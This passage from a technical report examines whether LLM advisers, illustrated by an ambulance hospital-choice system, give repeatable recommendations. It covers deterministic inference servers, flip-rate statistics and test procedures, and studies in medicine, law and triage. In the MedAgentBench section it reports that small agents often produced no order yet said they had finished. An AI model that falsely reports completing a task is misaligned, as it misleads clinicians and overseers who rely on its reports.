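| vLLM, standard | 70 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FlashAttention-3 | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 | 0 | 192 | 13 |
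| SGLang, standard | 81 | 42 | 5 | 2 |
| SGLang deterministic, FlashAttention-3 | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 | 70 | 3 | 9 |
| Vosti | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

Qin and colleagues traced some of the mismatches to how FlashAttention-3 handles attention windows. In parts of Gemma3-4B, a token can attend only to a window of recent tokens. FlashAttention-3 uses a context-length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to apply that window, and the result also affects how it divides the additions. A long request can therefore change the rounding in another person's short request in the same batch.

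The counts in the table are not failure rates for real use, because the prompts were random tokens, with lengths chosen near the points where the software changes its method, and Qin and colleagues compared logits rather than finished answers. A mismatch in the last bit usually doesn't change the chosen token. But the results show that a deterministic mode that works with one model can fail with another, and that changing the attention kernel alone can break it. A supplier that says its server "runs in deterministic mode" should have to name the model and kernel it tested.

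Vosti, Qin and colleagues' server program, gave matching results in all 784 comparisons for each of seven Llama and Gemma models. It chooses its kernels once, at startup, and reuses cached results only if the preceding tokens are identical. A machine-checked proof shows that batching, chunking and caching can't change the logits. The proof assumes that the compiler and GPU behave as expected, and holds only for a fixed configuration. Vosti runs on a single GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, is one of these.

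### What determinism costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always divide the work in the fastest way. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second than its standard mode when all the requests were available from the start. A request that needs determinism can also slow down other users' requests. In one test, the system generated 931 tokens per second across 11 simultaneous requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

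LLM-42, their alternative, lets the server generate tokens in the usual fast way and checks them afterwards. After a fixed number of tokens, such as 64, it recomputes the same positions in a pass whose size never changes, so the additions always run in the same order. If the two versions agree, it releases the tokens. If they differ, it keeps everything before the first mismatch, uses the recomputed token at that point, discards the rest and resumes generating from there. It also replaces the cached results with those from the check, since rounding differences left in the cache could affect later tokens. Checking takes less time than generating because the GPU can process many positions at once. Developers can turn on checking for individual requests, and when one request in 11 was deterministic, the server still produced 911 tokens per second.

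Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, instead keeps the batch size constant when it generates answers, filling any empty places with dummy tokens. The batch size was 256 in their experiments. CoRun processes each prompt separately before generating the answer. The constant batch size works because most standard kernels give a request the same result anywhere in the batch, as long as the size doesn't change.

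| Method | Measured speed | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels | 24–36% fewer tokens per second in SGLang (Gond and colleagues); up to 74% fewer in vLLM (Zhao and colleagues) | Servers where few requests need determinism |
| LLM-42 | 2% fewer tokens per second with one deterministic request in 11 (Gond and colleagues) | Servers that need to share cached prompts between requests |
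| CoRun | 15–324% more tokens per second than vLLM's batch-invariant mode (Zhao and colleagues) | Services with few users at a time |

These figures come from different models, GPUs and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In tests where every request had to be deterministic, Gond and colleagues found LLM-42 faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The choice of model may explain part of the difference. Gond and colleagues measured speed only on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of its tokens on an 8-billion-parameter model, but 45% on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each team's system did well in that team's tests, so a buyer should test both systems on the traffic it expects.

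The evidence that CoRun is deterministic is also weaker than the evidence for its speed. Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical argument, but their experiment used only 32 prompts per model, each run alone and in a batch of 32, with at most eight tokens of output, whereas the Feynman answers didn't diverge until token 103. The test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which makes it stronger than its length suggests, but it didn't vary the order in which requests arrived.

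Determinism can also make an adviser miss its deadline. Gond and colleagues found that when conversational requests arrived at 12 per second, SGLang completed 99% of answers within 13.2 seconds in its standard mode and 28 seconds in its deterministic mode. At 18 per second, the figures were 17.4 and 71.1 seconds. The ambulance service in the earlier example required 99% of recommendations within 20 seconds. At both request rates, only the standard mode would have met that limit.

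### What the buyer of a hosted model can control

Most organisations rent access to a model that runs on the provider's servers, so they can't choose its kernels or see its batches. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove rounding differences, and some models no longer accept the setting. OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in 2023 to make outputs more consistent, but Hydari and Iqbal note that in a managed service a seed usually can't remove variation from batching, numerical routines or model version changes.

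The buyer has much more control over what happens before and after the model runs. Hydari and Iqbal suggest freezing the full text the model receives, including retrieved documents, the list of tools and any stored memory. During a test, the buyer can use recorded tool results instead of live ones. The buyer can also keep using the same version of the program that reads the model's answer, with the same rules for retries and timeouts. These steps may remove more variation than a deterministic server would, since such a server can still give different answers when the model's input changes.

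Renting a dedicated server is only a partial solution. It keeps out other customers' requests, but the customer's own requests still form batches of varying size.

A contract for a hosted model should therefore require determinism only if the provider guarantees it in writing. The guarantee should specify the model version and whether it covers batching, chunking and cache reuse. Without this guarantee, the buyer can still require the same recommendation every time the input is the same, and measure how often the adviser meets this requirement.

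### Ways to build a deterministic adviser

An organisation that needs identical output can run an open model itself in a deterministic mode. It then has to keep the same server software and compiler versions, the same attention kernel, and the same type and number of GPUs.

A service with light traffic can use a simpler method and process one request at a time. Gond and colleagues note that turning off batching would make the model's output deterministic, but they reject this for large services because it wastes most of the server's capacity. The ambulance service makes only 10,000 recommendations a year, or about 27 a day, so it could leave that capacity unused. It would also have to fix how the server splits prompts and turn off cache reuse, since Qin and colleagues found in tests that reuse alone can change the logits. The drawback would be delays at the busiest moments. If each answer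 took two seconds and ten calls came in together, the last dispatcher would wait 20 seconds.

Another method is to reuse stored answers. It works with hosted models too, but only where inputs recur. The ambulance adviser's input includes the crew's own words and the current bed counts, so inputs would almost never match exactly. Leaving the bed counts out of the comparison would produce more matches, but it could send a patient to a hospital that had filled up since the first call. Stored answers are much better suited to a dosing adviser that takes a few fixed fields. With 40 drugs, six age bands and five levels of kidney function, there are 1,200 possible inputs, so pharmacists can and should check every stored answer.

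In a third design, an ordinary program makes the decision instead of the language model. In the ambulance service, the model would read the crew's report and fill in a form with fields such as "suspected stroke: yes". The program would then choose the hospital by applying the rules on beds, stroke units and driving times, and the model would write the explanation for the dispatcher.

The program always names the same hospital when given the same form and data, so testing it with completed forms will produce a flip rate of zero. That result doesn't measure how the adviser handles real reports. For example, a crew might write "slurred speech, smells of alcohol". If the model marks a suspected stroke on one run and not on the next, the program may choose two different hospitals. The test therefore has to start from the crew's report. It also has to compare the explanation with the decision,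 because the model could give reasons for a hospital that the program rejected.

This design still has the advantage of confining the language model's influence on the decision to a few fields that a dispatcher can see and correct. It suits decisions whose rules people can write down. If a decision depends on weighing a long, unusual history, the model would make much of the judgement while filling in the form, so its entries would be unstable.

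Where two options are nearly tied, a deterministic adviser may simply repeat a choice that rounding made.

### A test that varies the load and the cache

If a tester sends the same request 1,000 times to an idle server and waits for each answer before sending the next, the batch size is always one, so even a server with no deterministic mode could pass. The following procedure varies the conditions that change in real use, and assumes that the testers control the server.

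1. Record the configuration, including the attention kernel and the number of GPUs. Save the complete input for each case, with all retrieved data and tool results. If the adviser samples at random, give each case a fixed seed.
2. Run each case alone with an empty cache and keep the result as the reference. Let the answer reach its normal length, including any reasoning, since a short test can end before the first difference appears.
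3. Run each case again alongside 1, 7 and 31 other requests, and then at the request rate of the busiest hour. Include some very long requests, and start the others at random moments so that the batch changes while the server is generating the answer.
4. Run each case straight after itself, then after a different case with the same standing instructions, and then after enough unrelated traffic to push its results out of the cache.
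5. If the server can split prompts in different ways, repeat the cases with several piece sizes. Then restart the server and run them again. If the service uses several machines, run them on each one.
6. Compare every result with its reference. Compare the logits bit by bit if the software makes them available, and otherwise compare the tokens. For each mismatch, note the conditions, the position of the first different token and whether the recommendation changed.

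The test report should give the number of matches separately for each condition, as Qin and colleagues do, because a perfect score for batching can otherwise hide a failure in cache reuse. A single mismatch shows that the system isn't deterministic, but a clean result is weaker evidence, so the test needs many cases. For a limit of one mismatch in 1,000 cases, each condition needs about 3,000 clean cases, as in the ambulance service's feasibility test, and they must all be different. Running 30 cases 100 times each isn't enough, because most of the near-ties may be in untested cases.

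With a hosted model, the testers can't see the batch or empty the cache, but they can send the same saved inputs at different hours and on different days, in bursts and after long pauses. They won't know which conditions they covered, and the provider may change its servers the following week, so a test that finds no differences in the outputs applies only to the period when it was run.

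## Measuring whether the same case gets the same recommendation

An adviser that isn't deterministic can still give the same recommendation each time, so testers need to measure how often its recommendation changes when they resubmit a case. The result depends on which cases they choose and how many times they run each one.

### How many runs it takes to see a flip

Suppose that for one particular patient, the ambulance adviser names hospital A with probability 0.9 and hospital B with probability 0.1, independently on each run. Two runs disagree if one names A and the other names B, which happens 18% of the time:

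0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

A tester who runs this case five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) of getting the same hospital every time. The tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing both hospitals recommended. The table gives the chance of seeing both for other splits.

| Split between A and B | 2 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 299 |
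| 90/10 | 18% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 70/30 | 42% | 83% | 97% | 9 |
| 55/45 | 49.5% | 93% | 99.7% | 6 |

Testers can report flips in two ways, and the numbers can differ a lot. They can count the cases in which the recommendation changed at least once. That share rises with the number of runs: a set of 90/10 cases would show flips in 41% of cases after five runs and in 65% after ten. Or they can count pairs of runs. If five runs of a case give A four times and B once, four of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the pairwise flip rate for that case is 40%. For K runs in which option i came up nᵢ times, the formula is:

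pairwise flip rate = 1 − Σᵢ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (K(K − 1))

This is a crude estimate for a single case. Five runs of the 90/10 case usually give 0% and can never give 18%. But averaged over many such cases, the estimate is 18% whether testers run each case twice or 20 times. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinical agents, recommends the pairwise rate because it lets readers compare studies that used different numbers of runs.

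A team limited to 1,000 runs can usually estimate the average flip rate better by running 500 cases twice each than by running 50 cases 20 times each, because flips tend to cluster in a few cases and a small sample may not include those cases. But to find out which cases are split, the team needs to run each case many times.

The ambulance service requires that at least 98% of cases get the same answer in all five runs. This is looser than it looks, because an adviser that splits 90/10 between two answers on one case in 20, and never varies on the rest, would be right at the limit.

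### A test procedure

1. Choose the cases. Take a random sample of real cases and a separate set of close calls. To find close calls, ask two experts to decide each case separately and keep the ones on which they disagree. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used court records in a similar way and drew 500 questions from US appeals in which one judge had dissented. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows how strongly flips can cluster in close calls. A model called Jev judged five times whether each of a set of answers met a marking criterion. On one test set it changed its verdict on about 3% of the items. Every change was on an item for which its average probability of "met" was within 0.1 of 0.5.

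2. Save the inputs as for a determinism test, and record which model version answers each request. A service may accept an alias such as "latest", and the provider can point that alias at a new model halfway through the test.

3. Run each case in a fresh session, with any cache of finished answers turned off, because otherwise the adviser may simply repeat what it said before. Use the temperature that the adviser will have in live use, but a different random seed for each run. Go through the whole list of cases once and then start again, so that a gradual change in the service affects all the cases alike. Five runs per case are a reasonable number for the random sample, and 30 for the close calls.

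4. Extract the recommendation. When Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the clinical content of orders, they counted a different drug, dose or test code as a change, but not a different time stamp. "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" with the same code were the same order. Such choices can change the result a great deal: if they had counted the labels as well, one of their set-ups would have gone from no differences in clinical content to differences in 10 of 21 tasks. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used a second call to the model to get a one-line answer from a long legal analysis. A tester who does this should check some of the extractions by hand. If a run gives no recommendation, count that as a separate answer instead of leaving the run out.

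5. Report the number of runs, the average pairwise flip rate, the share of cases that flipped at least once, and the count of each answer for every case. An average alone can mislead. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two language models changed their minds about which of two answers was better. Both had an average flip rate of about 14% over 29 tasks. On many tasks they never flipped, but each had eight tasks with a rate above 20%, and one model reached 56% on a reasoning task. A hospital can use this information, because it can look for what the unstable cases have in common.

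### The Princeton metrics

Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, divide the reliability of AI agents into four dimensions:

- consistency: whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task;
- robustness: whether it keeps working when the wording, the data format or the tools change;
- predictability: whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds;
- safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm follows.

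They measure consistency in four ways, each on a scale where 1 means no variation.

| Metric | What it compares between runs | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Whether the agent succeeded | (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs |
| Choice of actions | How often the agent used each type of action | 1 minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ |
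| Order of actions | The sequence of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one sequence into the other |
| Resources | Cost, time and number of calls | exp(−v), where v is the average ratio of standard deviation to mean |

The outcome formula is a correction. Version 2 of the preprint divided the sample variance of a task's results, s², by p̂(1 − p̂), the spread that a task with that success rate should have, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But for results that are either 1 (success) or 0 (failure), the sample variance over K runs is always

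s² = K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

so the success rate cancels out of the score:

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂)) = 1 − K/(K − 1) = −1/(K − 1)

With five runs, every task with mixed results therefore scored −0.25, whether the agent had solved it once or four times. The software then raised negative scores to 0. Four outside readers reported the error, which is explained on the project's results page, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The final version of the paper, published in 2026, uses (2p̂ − 1)². An agent that solves a task in four of five runs now scores 0.36, and one that solves it in three scores 0.04, so outcome scores from the preprint are not comparable with the new ones.

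The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because five results can never split evenly. Princeton chose this version deliberately, to describe the runs it had observed and not to estimate a long-run rate. A reader can convert a score C into a pairwise flip rate with

pairwise flip rate = (1 − C)/2 × K/(K − 1)

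The tracker's outcome scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, this means that out of two attempts at the same task, one succeeded and the other failed about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent.

The scores cover 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve web pages and files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. They found that accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The agents tended to choose similar actions on each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely.

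Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. A buyer therefore shouldn't assume that a more capable model will change its recommendations less often.

These results are only indirect evidence about advisers. The agents carried out multi-step tasks, which gave them more chances to diverge than a single recommendation would, and the team tested only one agent design per benchmark.

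### Flip rates in medicine and law

Bellibatlu and colleagues studied changes that don't affect an outcome score, such as a switch from one wrong order to another. They took 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which an agent reads patient records and writes orders, such as referrals or medication requests. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, did each task five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7. The table covers the tasks in which the agent wrote an order in at least one run.

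| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed at least once | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing on some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Pairwise flip rate of orders | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

At the higher temperature, Llama's orders varied in all 43 tasks, but the benchmark's verdict changed in only 21. In almost all of the other 22, the agent failed every time, but in different ways. Those differences would matter to a doctor because a wrong dose and a missing referral cause different harm. Missing orders are particularly hard to notice. In the 26 tasks where Llama's order was missing on some runs, 72 runs produced no order, and in 61 of those the agent reported that it had finished.

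The study doesn't show that a competent adviser would behave like this. Both models were small and compressed to run on a single consumer graphics card, and they passed at most 31% of their runs. Neither model passed all five runs of a task while changing the clinical content of its orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues claim only that such variation exists and that a benchmark score can hide it.

A stronger model gave much more consistent recommendations in telephone triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a caller needs care. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, ran GPT-5.2 ten times on each of 50 written scenarios, in four set-ups, to recommend one of five levels of urgency. The first set-up gave the model only the scenario and definitions of the levels. The second added web search, and the third added the text of the relevant nursing guideline. In the fourth, their own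 system, the model answers the guideline's yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule turns the answers into a recommendation.

| Set-up | Average accuracy | Scenarios that flipped | Right on all ten runs | Wrong on all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 66% | 10 | 28 | 12 |
| Web search | 71% | 13 | 28 | 9 |
| Guideline text | 92% | 6 | 43 | 1 |
| ALLMTS | 97% | 3 | 47 | 0 |

ALLMTS uses the design in which an ordinary program makes the final decision, so its three flips must have come from the model's part of the work, such as choosing the guideline or answering its questions. However, the comparison favours ALLMTS because the guideline's publisher wrote each scenario to test a particular question in that guideline. Janiszewski and colleagues, whose company works with the publisher, acknowledge this circularity. On two sets of outside cases, the system's accuracy was only 41% and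 58%, partly because the case descriptions left out details needed to answer the guideline's questions.

Comparisons with doctors are harder to interpret. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) used a 2017 survey in which 137 physicians rated how likely they were to discuss services such as cancer screening with two hypothetical patients. They gave the same survey to seven models from 2025 and had each model answer as 137 physicians of varying age, sex and experience. On the five-point scale, the typical standard deviation was 0.40 to 0.55 for the models, depending on the patient and the length of the visit, and 0.77 to 1.39 for the real physicians.

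These figures don't show that models are more repeatable than doctors, because neither figure comes from giving the same case twice to one doctor, or to one model with unchanged instructions. The models' greater uniformity also had a drawback. Avnat and colleagues describe lifestyle services such as diet and exercise as highly beneficial, but in short visits 9% of the simulated physicians said they would probably discuss them, compared with 38% of the real physicians.

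In early 2025, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same legal question repeatedly. They asked three models which party should win in each of 500 questions, repeating each question 20 times per model at a temperature of zero. Claude 3.5 flipped, giving both answers at least once, on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, whose temperature they couldn't change, flipped on 14 of 50 questions. Newer models have replaced all four, and the questions were hard by design, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary legal work today.

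They also found that the models mostly flipped on different questions, with correlations of only 0.12 to 0.18 between their stability scores. An organisation that changes models should therefore expect different unstable cases, and its old list of cases to watch may not help. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The models had weighed the arguments differently. In cases like these, a flip may mean that the question is open.

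### Stable answers can be wrong

The main objection to measuring repeatability is that it doesn't measure correctness, so a high score may make people trust bad advice. *When Stability Fails* gives an extreme example. In its tests, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to select genes from a table of statistical results, using only the numbers in the table. Each task was run ten times to measure stability, and a standard statistical program supplied the reference answer.

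Each score is a Jaccard index, which is the number of genes that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they share no genes. In one task, each model had to pick the top 20 genes from a group close to the cut-off for statistical significance. All three models had a stability of 1.00. Their agreement with the reference was 1.00 for Gemini, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and 0.00 for Claude. If both lists have 20 genes, a score of 0.14 means they share about five. In a separate ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

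This is a single dataset, and some failures may have a simple cause, such as a model misreading the table. But a repeatability test wouldn't detect that cause either. An ordinary program can also do this task perfectly, so nobody needs a language model for it.

The triage study shows the same problem in a more realistic setting. With the model alone, ten scenarios flipped, and exactly ten were right on some runs and wrong on others. These must be the same ten scenarios, so the 12 that were wrong on every run never flipped, and the model gave each of them the same wrong urgency level all ten times. Those 12 account for about 70% of the model's errors, so a hospital that investigated only the flips would have missed most of the errors.

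*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that choose one of the given options and attach a probability to each. Across three runs, Luna Decisions always chose the same option on the questions it answered validly every time, and its accuracy was 89.08% in each run. JEV's accuracy stayed between 88.0% and 88.3%, but it changed its choice on 24 of 1,273 questions. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent solved 16.7% of its tasks and another agent solved 79.1%, but their outcome consistency scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.81.

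This is why accuracy needs its own requirement, but the repeatability test is still useful because it gives a minimum error rate. If a case has only one right answer and two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The error rate must therefore be at least half the pairwise flip rate. For example, an adviser with a pairwise flip rate of 8% is wrong at least 4% of the time. Testers can calculate this minimum without knowing any of the right answers, which helps when a decision's outcome takes years to appear. A low flip rate doesn't show that the error rate is low, however, because a flip rate of zero is compatible with any error rate.

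### What to do about split cases

Fixing the random seed, where the service allows it, is the easiest way to stop flips, but the recommendation still depends on which seed is used. Suppose the adviser names hospital A with probability 0.55 and hospital B with probability 0.45. With a fixed seed and all else equal, it names the same hospital each time, and the measured flip rate falls from 49.5% to zero. Yet it would still send about 45 of 100 such patients to B, and a new seed could reassign many of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the same point about their own test, noting that a fixed seed would have made their five runs repeats of a single draw. The test procedure therefore uses a different seed for each run, even if the live adviser uses a fixed one.

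Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody case by tossing a coin. Fixing a model's random seed is like tossing the coin in advance and writing down the result, because the recommendation can then be repeated but still depends on chance.

Another remedy is to run the adviser five times on the same case and take the majority answer. This works well when the adviser gives one answer much more often than the others, but it hardly helps when the answers are close to evenly split.

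| Split between A and B | Two single runs disagree | Two majorities of five disagree | Chance that a majority names B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 70/30 | 42% | 27% | 16% |
| 55/45 | 49.5% | 48% | 41% |

In the 55/45 case, reducing the disagreement to 1.7% would take a vote of about 560 runs. Voting also makes the adviser's most common answer more frequent, whether or not it is right. If B is the right hospital in the 70/30 case, a single run recommends it 30% of the time, but a majority vote of five runs recommends it only 16% of the time. Voting would also not have corrected the 12 triage scenarios that the model got wrong every time.

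For near ties, it is better to show the person the split. The ambulance service could run the adviser five times and show a recommendation only if all five runs agree. Otherwise the screen would show both hospitals with their counts, such as "A: 3, B: 2", and the dispatcher would choose. Under this rule, the dispatcher would decide 93% of submissions of the 55/45 case, 41% of the 90/10 case and 5% of a 99/1 case. The chance that two submissions of the 55/45 case produce opposite recommendations would fall from 49.5% to about 0.2%.

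The extra work for dispatchers may be small. If 5% of the service's 10,000 yearly cases were split 90/10, 2% were split 55/45 and the rest were stable, the rule would refer about 390 cases a year, or roughly one a day. All five runs would have to finish within the 20-second limit, which is easier if the server can run them in parallel.

The rule also changes what the repeatability test should count. Two submissions of the same 90/10 case will produce one firm "A" and one split result about 48% of the time. That is much less harmful than a switch from a firm "A" to a firm "B", so the testers should report the two changes separately. They should also limit the share of cases that the adviser may refer, since an adviser that referred every case would never switch from one firm recommendation to another.

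The screen should show how the five runs split when they disagree. Otherwise it should show only the recommendation and the reasons for it, without presenting the agreement as a sign that the advice is right.

Sometimes the service can settle a near tie itself. If the adviser's recommendations are split because both hospitals have beds and suitable staff, a written rule such as "choose the shorter drive" gives every similar patient the same answer for a reason the dispatcher can explain. If they are split because the crew's report is ambiguous, as with slurred speech in a patient who smells of alcohol, the dispatcher can ask the crew for the missing detail, which more runs of the adviser can't supply.

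## Testing whether advice survives small changes of input

A repeatability test submits the same case again, which rarely happens in live use. Two paramedics describe the same patient in different words, and the bed register may list the hospitals in a new order after an update. Neither difference should affect which hospital the adviser recommends, but a new fact about the patient sometimes should. To test both requirements, testers need pairs of inputs that differ in one known way.

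### What makes a change small

The number of characters that differ between two inputs is a poor guide to whether the advice should differ. If a paramedic means to type "there is now bleeding from the ear" but misses the "w", "now" becomes "no" and a serious symptom is reported as absent. Another paramedic could reword the whole report without changing any fact that affects the choice of hospital.

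Testers should therefore classify each change as decision-preserving, if the recommendation should stay the same, or decision-relevant, if it should change. The same edit can be either, depending on the case. Lengthening the drive to Central from 12 to 13 minutes rarely matters, but lengthening it from 29 to 31 rules Central out. A patient's sex is irrelevant to a sprained wrist but not to lower abdominal pain, which pregnancy can cause. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of language models with physicians, used a list of gender-related terms to remove such cases before swapping the patient's gender in the rest.

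Some rewordings of a question should change the answer from yes to no without changing the decision. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models whether insurance policies covered particular losses. In one example, a contractor called John has insurance for "landscaping" and installs an in-ground trampoline. They worded each question in nine ways, including "is John not covered by the insurance?" A consistent model that answers yes to the original question must answer no to this one. Testers must translate both answers into decisions, such as "covered", before comparing them.

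### A procedure for paired tests

1. Start from the saved inputs of the repeatability test. For each case, write several decision-preserving versions, such as a paraphrase, a new order of options, a more anxious tone or the same quantity in another unit. Real reports are the best source of wording. Change one thing at a time, so that a flip has only one possible cause.

2. Write at least one decision-relevant version of each case, and record the correct new recommendation before running anything. Place some of these versions just on either side of a threshold.

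3. Have at least two experts who didn't write the changes confirm the labels. They should decide each version without seeing the original, because people who see both can tell what answer the tester expects. Gourabathina's team never showed a physician two versions of the same case. This step is especially important if a language model wrote the versions, since a model that makes a patient sound more anxious may also add a symptom. Discard or correct any version whose label the experts reject, and report how many there were.

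4. Run the original and every version at least twice each, in fresh sessions and in mixed order.

5. For decision-preserving changes, subtract the disagreement between identical runs from the disagreement between versions. For decision-relevant changes, count how often the adviser gives the correct new recommendation. Report each type of change separately, with the direction of the flips.

### Subtracting the disagreement between identical runs

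Suppose the testers have 1,000 cases, each with one paraphrase. Two runs on identical input give different recommendations 18% of the time, averaged over the originals and the paraphrases. A run on the original and a run on its paraphrase differ 21% of the time. Without the identical runs, the testers might blame the wording for all 21 points. Only 3 of them can be put down to it:

21% − 18% = 3 percentage points

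Both the original and the paraphrase have to be run repeatedly with identical input. If the original splits 60/40 between two hospitals and the paraphrase always names the first, two runs of the original disagree 48% of the time, while a run of the original and a run of the paraphrase disagree 40% of the time. Subtracting the original's figure alone would give −8 points, although the wording clearly has an effect. Runs of the paraphrase never disagree with each other, so the average for the two versions is 24%, and subtracting that gives 16 points.

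There is an exact relation behind this. If the adviser recommends option i with probability pᵢ on the original and qᵢ on the paraphrase, and separate runs are independent, then

disagreement between versions − average disagreement within versions = ½ Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The result is zero only if the wording leaves every probability unchanged. Because the formula squares the differences, a small result can come from a large shift. With two options, a result of 3 points could mean that 3 cases in 100 reverse completely and the rest don't change. It could also mean that every case shifts by about 17 points, for instance because the model names Central in 80% of runs instead of 98%. Testers have to look at individual cases to tell which happened.

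The 3-point difference could also be due to chance. With 1,000 independent pairs of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. Detecting a true 3-point difference 80% of the time would take about 2,700 pairs of each kind.

A requirement should usually limit the full 21%, because a patient whose hospital is decided by chance is no better off when that chance comes from sampling. Engineers can use the subtraction to decide what to repair. Here, standardising the wording would remove only about 3 of the 21 points, so they should work on the near ties first.

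### An adviser that never changes its answer

The ambulance service tests changes of input that should alter the advice as well as changes that should not. An adviser that always answers "Central" would pass every test of the second kind, but would fail a test in which Central has no beds left.

Subtraction alone can also make an unreliable adviser look reliable. An adviser that picks one of the three hospitals at random disagrees with itself in 67% of identical pairs and 67% of paraphrased pairs, so the difference is zero. When the testers rule out the hospital it named, it will by chance name a different one 67% of the time. A test report therefore needs to include the disagreement between identical runs, the extra disagreement caused by wording, and the adviser's response to relevant changes.

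### Probabilities worded as gains or losses

A 60% chance that an investment pays off is also a 40% chance that it doesn't. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used this equivalence to create wording changes that don't change the underlying decision. The study started with 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes, each checked by two reviewers. In one, a person is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. Each scenario was presented with four probabilities of success, from 20% to 80%, and in three wordings, which gave the chance of success, the chance of failure, or the chance of a neutral "positive outcome". This produced 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" at a temperature of zero.

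Giving the chance of failure instead of the chance of success changed the answer in 32.4% of comparisons. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In the most common of these, the answer was "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure.

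The rate is 32% or 0.6%, depending on whether the requirement counts "uncertain" as a separate recommendation. It should if the client would act differently on it, and most people would treat "don't invest" differently from "I can't say".

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a model's answer changed when they repeated the same prompt, using 32 of the scenarios, three of the models and more conversational prompts. Answers differed 7.1% of the time between identical prompts and 34.3% of the time between prompts with opposite wordings, so about 27 percentage points were due to the wording.

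People who mention the chance of failure in conversation may be hinting at their doubts, and a good adviser has some reason to take this into account. That reason is much weaker when the wording comes from a form, because the form's designer chose the words.

The researchers tried two remedies. An instruction to ignore whether the prompt used positive or negative terms reduced the changes from 34.2% to 22.8%. Stating both probabilities in one standard sentence reduced them to 6.7%, about the same as the disagreement between identical runs. This is expected, because the standard sentence makes the two versions the same input, so only run-to-run variation is left. The remedy is still useful, but software for live use would first have to find the probability in whatever the user wrote, while the researchers' templates already marked where it was.

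The scenarios contain very little information, and most have no agreed right answer, so the benchmark shows that the advice depends on the wording, but not which version is better.

### How the patient describes the symptoms

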